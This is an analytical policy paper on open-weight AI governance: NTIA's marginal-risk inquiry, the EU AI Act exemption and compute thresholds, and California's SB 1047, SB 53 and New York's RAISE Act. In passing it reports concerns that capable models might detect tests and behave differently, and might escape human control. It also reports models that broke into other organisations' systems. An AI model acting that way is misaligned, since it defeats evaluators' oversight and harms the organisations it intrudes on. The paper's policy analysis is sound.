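NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) adopted the marginal approach and made it stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. If a policy would restrict publication, the risk also had to exceed the risk from weights already in circulation, because no government can recall those.

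Few of the risks passed this test. On biological and chemical weapons, the agency found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help than sources on the internet. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The marginal risk in cybersecurity was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. The best-documented harm was the use of models to make sexual images of real people and of children, but it fell outside the inquiry's main scope because those models are far smaller than the order's threshold.

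The agency considered three options: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and simply promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It argued that restrictions could slow safety research, push talent and investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters had also claimed that the US constitution protects sharing weights as free speech. The agency therefore recommended that the government not restrict weights "at this time", but collect evidence, develop indicators and thresholds of danger, and keep the power to impose limits later. The NTIA press release, headed "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", was more enthusiastic than the report, in which the agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

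In the framework's terms, this was not a major policy change, because after the inquiry developers still decided for themselves whether to publish.

### Does the method look backwards?

The main objection is that assessments of marginal risk cover existing models, but policy has to deal with future ones. NTIA accepted much of this, writing that most research covers models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous weights were public. MIRI explained in its comment why testing before release might not solve the problem. Users keep finding new ways to prompt, fine-tune and extend a model, so a model that passes its tests could become dangerous later. More capable models might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

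Because NTIA's test compares each new model with weights already in circulation, each release raises the baseline for the next. Several releases could each add a little danger and together add a lot. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another, but its test has no way to add up small increases.

Defenders of the method can reply that its conclusions are open to revision. Kapoor and colleagues expected risks to change as models and defences improved, and in the sixth step analysts identify the assumptions they should check again. For instance, open-weight models had become much better at hacking by 2026, so analysts needed to recheck the assumption that better models would not greatly favour attackers.

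NTIA also proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning. Hugging Face (2024) had told the agency that comparable open models had followed every recent prominent closed model. Officials could therefore test closed models for dangers and prepare before the weights of similar models appeared.

This answers the objection only if the warning comes early enough. In 2024, Hyperdimensional put the lag at 12 to 18 months. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought it might grow because of rising costs and secrecy. But by late 2026, most estimates had fallen to between three and ten months. The plan also needs an agency to keep monitoring, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the inquiry.

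The disagreement about timing rests on one about the burden of proof. The marginal approach allows publication until someone shows that it adds danger. Hyperdimensional argued that safety advocates should have to show this, because restrictions would require so much government control over how people use computers. MIRI wanted developers to show that a release is safe, because nobody can undo a mistake. Better measurements could not settle which side should carry the burden. Kapoor and colleagues left out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, which were MIRI's chief concern. They also acknowledged that their method cannot weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

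### Did the two sides learn from each other?

The spread of the concept of marginal risk seems at first to support the hypothesis that opponents can learn from each other, especially in a respected professional forum. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had set out the idea in a policy brief in December 2023. About a month after the inquiry opened, Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, told a panel that his agency had "already learned" to focus on marginal risks, according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*. The agency later reported that commenters generally agreed with the approach. In July 2026, *Open weights, open questions*, in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, still called the brief "the backbone of the policy conversation".

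But Davidson ran the agency and belonged to neither camp. His remark shows that a decision-maker had adopted an idea, probably from the research rather than the comments, since the submissions from Stanford, OpenAI and MIRI are all dated March 27. The method confirmed what supporters of openness already believed. MIRI made a few similar comparisons, such as between AI models and search engines, but still asked for proof of safety. Its concession about current models is not clear evidence of learning either, because nothing in the comment suggests that it had previously thought them catastrophic. A public inquiry is also a poor forum for changing minds, because commenters write separately and need not answer one another.

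The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, held discussions closer to the forum the framework describes. It brought together people from Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, along with academics and former officials. One participant, Elizabeth Seger, had led a 2023 paper warning that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. Another, Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, had co-written the marginal-risk paper. Their joint report, *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, came out in July 2024, a week before NTIA's. It described the ideological conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps as receding, and separated areas of emerging consensus from questions that needed more research.

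This is better evidence for the hypothesis, because people who had argued for different policies signed the same text. It is still limited, since people who agree to join such a group are probably more open to compromise than those who stay away, and a joint text does not show who changed their mind. The participants also could not commit their employers to anything. That same summer, supporters and opponents of a California AI safety bill were publicly fighting over open models.

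### Who supplies the evidence

Officials can learn from a public inquiry only if the comments contain evidence. Critics of the AI industry fear that companies have an advantage here because they know the most about the technology and could overwhelm an agency with technical claims. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (November 2026) tested this using comments on AI policy from 40 US federal dockets, the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information. They included only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They used language models to help extract the sources that each comment cited and sort them into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites.

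Companies cited fewer sources than the critics feared. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did. Trade associations cited far more law and government material than individual companies did, which suggests that businesses leave some of this work to the associations that represent them. Citing one's own work was common in every kind of organisation, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of these citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

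Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the fear that companies capture regulators through information. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow it. The counts support the first conclusion better than they support these labels. A group can cite a hundred papers that all favour one policy, and the study did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether officials paid attention. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. The search terms included "open model weights", so the NTIA inquiry may well be among the 40 dockets, but the study reports its findings for all subjects together. One of the regression models covers only 26 dockets.

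The study's largest limitation is that it excluded comments shorter than two pages. This removed 10,452 of the 13,698 comments, including 8,327 from individuals. The researchers also removed duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments to analyse. These exclusions are defensible in a study of citations, because short comments rarely cite anything and earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. But the results describe organisations and unusually thorough individuals, not everyone who wrote in. Hobbyists who run open models at home are among those most likely to send a few paragraphs with no references, and such letters can still show legislators how many people care about an issue.

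## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

In March 2024, while NTIA was still collecting comments, the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act, which covers open-weight models. The Act imposes duties on developers but does not require them to get permission before publishing weights. It exempts open models, except the most powerful ones, from some of these duties.

### How the exemption entered the Act

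The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the draft and must agree on a final text. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing. As Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, it did not mention general-purpose AI, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. The omission became obvious when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

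| Date | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | Regulate uses of AI, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2022 | Council | Extend some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose AI, with no general exemption for open source |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Exempt open-source components, but give every "foundation model" new duties, even under an open licence |
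| December 2023 | All three, in a provisional deal | Give all general-purpose models basic duties, relieve open ones of some, and add duties for the most powerful |

Open-source organisations wanted more than the Parliament offered. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, the dataset group LAION and the think tank Open Future published a joint paper. They asked for duties that took account of how open developers work, and for confirmation that sharing a component in a public repository would not by itself make someone a regulated supplier. Writing the paper together counts as coordination as the framework defines it.

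Closed labs lobbied too, mostly to reduce their own obligations. In a 2022 paper to EU officials, later obtained by *Time*, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory predicts that closed labs will support restrictions on their open rivals, but this paper does not support that prediction. Nobody outside the private meetings knows what the companies said in them.

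By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards tiered rules, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. The governments of France, Germany and Italy then objected to binding rules for foundation models, and a negotiating meeting in November broke down over the issue. The three governments' joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

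Many observers attributed the French position to Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, which had published its first model's weights in September. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to Mistral and France's digital minister until 2022, warned that the rules could kill the company. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha made a similar case.

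The documents show what the three governments proposed and what Mistral said in public. They don't show that Mistral's lobbying changed the French government's position, though Cédric O's connections make that a reasonable inference. The lobbying doesn't explain Italy's position well, because Italy had no comparable company. The three governments had also begun to coordinate their industrial policy on AI at a meeting in Rome in October, and they had their own reasons for wanting a European competitor to the American labs.

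### What open models escape, and what they don't

The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists four duties for anyone who supplies a general-purpose model. The developer must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two. Those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there, as the accounting firm BDO notes in *Navigating the AI Act*.

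The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties because a published model already supplies much of what the documentation would contain. Weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two matters remain. Publishing a dangerous model's design makes it easier to inspect but does not reduce the danger. *Recital 104*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, states that an open licence is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model that presents a systemic risk.

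To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Act does not define "open source" beyond this, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). A developer can also lose the exemption by charging money, but placing a model in an open repository does not count as charging, according to the recital text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

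The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarify parts of the Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it bans commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because it has such a clause, set at 700 million users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which has a revenue threshold, probably does not qualify for the same reason, so a model widely described as open may not be exempt. Hobbyists are less affected, because the guidelines generally treat someone who fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used in the original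 training.

### The line at 10^25

The Act presumes that a model presents a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The presumption applies whether or not the model is open, as the think tank CSIS explains in *DeepSeek*. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

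A developer whose model reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and must update the threshold as technology changes.

A common rule of thumb gives the computation used in training:

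operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. The further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use about twice that many operations to reach the limit. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the limit.

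| Duty | DeepSeek R1 (below the line) | Llama 3.1 405B (above it) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Representative in the EU | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

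The R1 column assumes that the Commission accepts R1's MIT licence as open and does not designate the model individually. Both models came out before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

R1 also shows the weakness of a threshold based on training computation. It was one of the best reasoning models in the world when it appeared, but it fell well short of the threshold because DeepSeek had trained it efficiently. Training computation is easy to estimate in advance, so a developer can plan for the rules before spending money on training. But it is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

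### Mistral and Microsoft

On February 26, 2024, less than three months after the provisional deal, Mistral released its new flagship, Mistral Large, as a closed model. Microsoft would offer it through its Azure cloud service and invest €15 million in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament were furious. They had heard governments defend Mistral as Europe's independent, open alternative to American technology, and they now suspected that Microsoft had benefited from Mistral's lobbying. They based this suspicion mostly on the timing, which cannot show that Microsoft had any part in the lobbying the previous autumn.

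The agreement still helps show what held the alliance together. Mistral's decision to keep its best model closed is easier to explain if it had opposed the rules because of their cost to a small company than if it had believed that powerful models should be open. Duties on foundation models would burden Mistral whether or not it published weights. The timing also supports the cost explanation, because Mistral had begun selling access to a closed model, Mistral Medium, in December 2023, within days of the provisional deal and well before the Microsoft announcement.

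The Microsoft agreement does not make Mistral's whole position insincere. Mensch's main argument, that the law should regulate products, was consistent with selling a closed model through Microsoft. The company also kept publishing weights. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Mistral was presenting its Large 4 model as the strongest open-weight system built outside China. But the agreement shows that any shared commitment to openness was too weak to bind Mistral when it had a financial reason to sell a closed model.

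The French government also continued to support Mistral. A year later President Macron was urging people on television to download the company's chatbot. France apparently backed Mistral as a national champion and used openness as one argument for doing so. The open-source organisations wanted openness for its own sake, and they sometimes wanted more regulation than the companies did. Open Future, one of the groups behind the joint paper of July 2023, later objected in *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* that the Commission's template for training-data summaries did not require a full list of datasets. The companies and these groups seem to have formed an alliance of convenience, at least on the Act's treatment of models.

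### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for a year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported an official's complaint that larger companies were hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data. EuroProspects, a European affairs site, cites a review in which 97% of Chinese open models had permissive licences but only 12% disclosed basic training data. The exemption does not depend on publishing that data, so the low figure is better read as a sign that many developers may be neglecting the separate duty to summarise it. EuroProspects instead treats the figure as a failure to meet the legal definition of open source.

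Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office is adding 38 staff to monitor companies, and Fortune named OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples.

On September 1 the Commission announced that it had sent questions, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, which does not show whether they included any Chinese company that publishes model weights. The follow-up questions that became public in November went to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their models had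 broken into other organisations' systems.

A Commission spokesman said in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported. The Commission could carry out this threat against a closed model, but it could not recall existing copies of an open one, even if it stopped the developer from offering the model in Europe. For open models, the duties that apply before release therefore matter far more than the penalties that follow it.

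None of the major Chinese developers was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, while Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign may face more requests for information and more model evaluations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. No Chinese model developers were among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

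According to an analysis on Huxiu, their dilemma is that signing might lead Beijing to limit the export of weights, while not signing means higher compliance costs and no say in the rules. The same analysis claims that all frontier Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters bear the full systemic-risk duties, but the Act sets no such threshold. R1, with 671 billion parameters, shows how much a test based on parameter count can differ from the Act's own test.

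In October 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre confirmed that they were testing some Chinese models. Stanciuc reported that the Centre runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. An official said safety and security were not the main focus of the Centre's study. Testers could run a closed model on their own computers only if its developer cooperated.

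Even so, the tests cannot establish which models exceed the computation threshold. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but only the developer knows how many tokens it used in training. In an open letter in November, The Future Society and two other governance groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computation. Uuk (2026) summarised the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

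### Why Brussels could compromise

The situation in late 2023 was close to the "hurting stalemate" that, according to the framework, usually precedes a negotiated agreement. The Parliament's negotiators risked losing the whole Act if talks ran into the European elections of June 2024. The governments wanted one set of rules for the single market, and companies could not escape an EU regulation by moving to another member state. The Commission, with staff in every meeting, was well placed to act as a policy broker.

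Compromise was also easier because no negotiator was seriously proposing to ban the publication of weights. They could argue about which duties applied to which models, and it is easier to compromise on a numerical threshold than on a principle. The Parliament got binding rules for every general-purpose model, and the three governments got light rules for most of them. In the framework's terms, both sides gave way mainly on secondary beliefs. They also postponed much of the conflict by leaving the practical detail to a code of practice and allowing the threshold to be revised later.

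Economic interest is a simpler explanation and at least as good. In December 2023 no open-weight model was known to have crossed 10^25 operations, and the models that probably had, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, belonged to American companies. Europe's governments could accept the threshold because it did not yet burden their own developers. That changed in July 2024, a week before the Act entered into force, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was over the threshold, and Mistral released Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI later estimated was over it too.

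## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model, open or closed, that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In this respect the bill went further than the EU's AI Act. California's legislators therefore had to decide whether the state could prevent a model's publication altogether.

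### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. That is ten times the EU's threshold, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have escaped it. The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly
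- write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for secrets
- test before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

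### Why publishers of weights objected

The shutdown requirement caused the first alarm, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote the clause to exclude modified models outside the developer's control, and promised that downloaded models would not contain a "kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August that the clause still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The drafters may have thought the limit unnecessary there, because they classed even an unmodified copy as a "derivative". The final bill nevertheless added the words "controlled by a developer".

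Liability was a harder problem because a developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative, including copies fine-tuned by strangers, posed an unreasonable risk. The committee's analysis cited OpenAI as saying that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would have remained responsible until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

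The same duty was therefore more burdensome for open developers, who cannot stop others from fine-tuning their models. They would have needed good reason to think that their weights were safe even after someone removed the safeguards.

The bill made some allowance for marginal risk. Early drafts counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee narrowed this test in June because a robot that went on a stabbing spree might have escaped the law if its maker could have caused the same harm with a knife. The final bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release had not materially enabled.

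Startups that build on other people's weights feared being regulated as developers. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The June text does not support this, because its duties applied to people who had trained or fine-tuned a model with computing power above the thresholds. But the firm was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, and the legislature later set one at $10 million.

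### Supporters and opponents

| Type | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and associations | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| Researchers | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li |
| AI companies | Anthropic (with reservations, from August), Elon Musk of xAI | Meta, Google, OpenAI |
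| Investors | Small funds such as Lionheart Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Members of Congress | – | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other California Democrats |
| Unions | SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA | – |

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, several of them against their employers' stated position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered in June as willing to support the bill if it was amended, so civil-liberties groups did not all side with the technology industry.

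Some opponents shared a belief in openness. LeCun and Ng had signed Mozilla's statement the previous autumn, before the bill existed, and Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised their concerns in joint comments. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would deprive universities of the open models they depend on. She also had a commercial connection to the campaign through Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in her startup, World Labs.

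Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar argument in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA's month-old recommendation against restrictions, and predicted that companies facing liability for other people's misuse would stop publishing. She also objected to kill switches that would let developers turn off any copy, though the June amendments had largely addressed that concern. Lofgren and Eshoo represented districts in and around Silicon Valley, so their beliefs and their constituents' interests favored the same position.

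OpenAI (2024) had much less in common with these opponents. In its letter, it argued that national security was a federal responsibility, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that Washington should decide the balance between open and closed models, but it did not defend open weights. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce's allies included insurers, fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents companies that set up roadwork barriers. A general dislike of new liability explains their opposition better than any view about AI.

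The investors' campaign combined both motives. Y Combinator, which funds young startups, organised a letter from about 140 founders. Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, warned that the bill favoured closed models and that founders could face criminal charges. Wiener called the claim about criminal charges misleading. The bill required officers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a wilful falsehood, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been a crime. The firm complained that he had portrayed it as a fearmonger.

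Since OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, Anthropic is the only closed lab that partly fits the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory. Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe even when someone else misused the model, because developers can train models to refuse. That reasoning works much better for a company that keeps control of its weights than for one that publishes them. But Anthropic also asked for a high threshold for fine-tuning, which would help startups that modify open models.

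### The amendments

| Date | Change | Whose objection it answered | Did they move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early June | Shutdown duty no longer reached models available under standard licences | Open-source developers | Little; the California Chamber of Commerce, which had taken up their complaint, called the wording hard to interpret |
| June 18 | Shutdown of derivatives covered only those the developer controlled | The same | No; Andreessen Horowitz said the duty still reached published models |
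| June 18 | No exemption for models that developers certified as harmless before training | California Chamber of Commerce, which had called the exemption unusable | No; the change left every covered developer with the full duties |
| August 15 | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat; no new regulatory division; "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic | Yes |
| August 15 | No penalty of perjury | Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic | Only Anthropic |
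| August 15 | No rule requiring uniform prices | Startups and larger companies, including Anthropic | Only Anthropic |
| August 15 | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning | Open-source developers, Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic | Only Anthropic |

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains most of the August changes, which closely follow Anthropic's requests. In July, Anthropic (2024) had told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes, and otherwise only require them to publish a safety plan and be honest about it. It promised its support only if legislators accepted all of its proposals.

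Legislators accepted about half of Anthropic's proposed changes. They kept identity checks on large cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) nevertheless moved closer to supporting the bill than it had said it would, telling the governor in a second letter on August 21 that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain.

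Nobody else of comparable influence followed. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the "great improvements" but still opposed the bill, arguing that other states would host any weights that California restricted. The business coalition told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair it. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill is dated six days after the amendments. The sponsors had given up an agency, penalties and a legal standard but kept the ban on dangerous releases. This fits the framework's rule that coalitions give up secondary beliefs first.

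The opponents may have refused to move because many of them thought that a state should not regulate the development of models at all, which is a policy core belief about who should decide. Some companies may also have expected to defeat the bill, which would have left them no financial reason to settle for a cheaper version. By mid-August a veto looked possible, because Pelosi and eight other House Democrats had publicly opposed the bill, and the eight had written to the governor.

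### Votes, polls and the veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved an amended version on August 28, and the Senate approved that version by 30 to 9 the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, while the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48 to 16. Assembly members may change their votes after a roll call, which probably explains the difference. Both figures are short of the 54 votes the Assembly needs to override a veto.

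Both sides produced polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that support for the bill among Californians rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question included the claims that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California. Critics called the wording badly biased, and it is a poor description of a bill that applied only to models costing over $100 million. The institute's figures also deserve some caution, because few voters can have known much about the bill before a pollster described it to them.

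Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that a state law based on evidence might be justified if Congress did not act. He did not mention open weights, which had dominated much of the campaign against the bill.

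The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe the governor's explanation for the veto. He argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a bill that also covered smaller models, so the real causes were probably worry about the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. A law Newsom signed in 2025 supports part of this argument. It used the same computation threshold and applied its main duties only to large companies, so size was not a decisive objection, and how burdensome the duties were probably mattered more. This does not show which lobbyist, if any, persuaded him.

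### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models. Its three leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment, which had brought open and closed developers together earlier that year. The group recommended a policy of "trust but verify", and Senator Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on it. His office said the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

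In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the bill as passed forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

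| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who bears the main duties | Any developer spending over $100 million on a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
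| Shutdown duty | For copies the developer controls | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 also keeps protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, two parts of SB 1047 that even Lofgren had supported.

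Neither law exempts open weights. SB 53 counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so a company like Meta could release a covered model's weights as long as it published a truthful report on the model's risks when it did so. The duty to guard weights against theft applies only to unreleased weights. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The duty to report incidents may be lighter in practice for open developers, because they see less of what users do.

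Few open-weight developers meet both thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computation needed to meet the threshold, and nonprofits such as Ai2 have far less than $500 million in revenue. Large Chinese companies could meet both if they offer their models in California, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

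Anthropic changed its position most clearly. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, contrasting the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic had also objected to rigid rules in 2024, but in its August letter that year it warned that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak safety practices, and called for stronger incentives such as liability. SB 53 has no liability for catastrophes, so Anthropic accepted less than it had once considered essential.

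OpenAI and Meta did not endorse SB 53 while it was before the legislature, but both spoke approvingly of it after Newsom signed it. They may have become more open to state regulation, although the law also required little that they had not already promised. Andreessen Horowitz continued to oppose state regulation. With OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, it funded a political committee called Leading the Future, which chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. An investor in open models and an executive of a mostly closed lab now shared an interest in stopping state laws.

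### Attempts to override the states

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027. Congress could override both. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower bill. Their draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*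 (2026) reported that the draft also required audits of frontier labs twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

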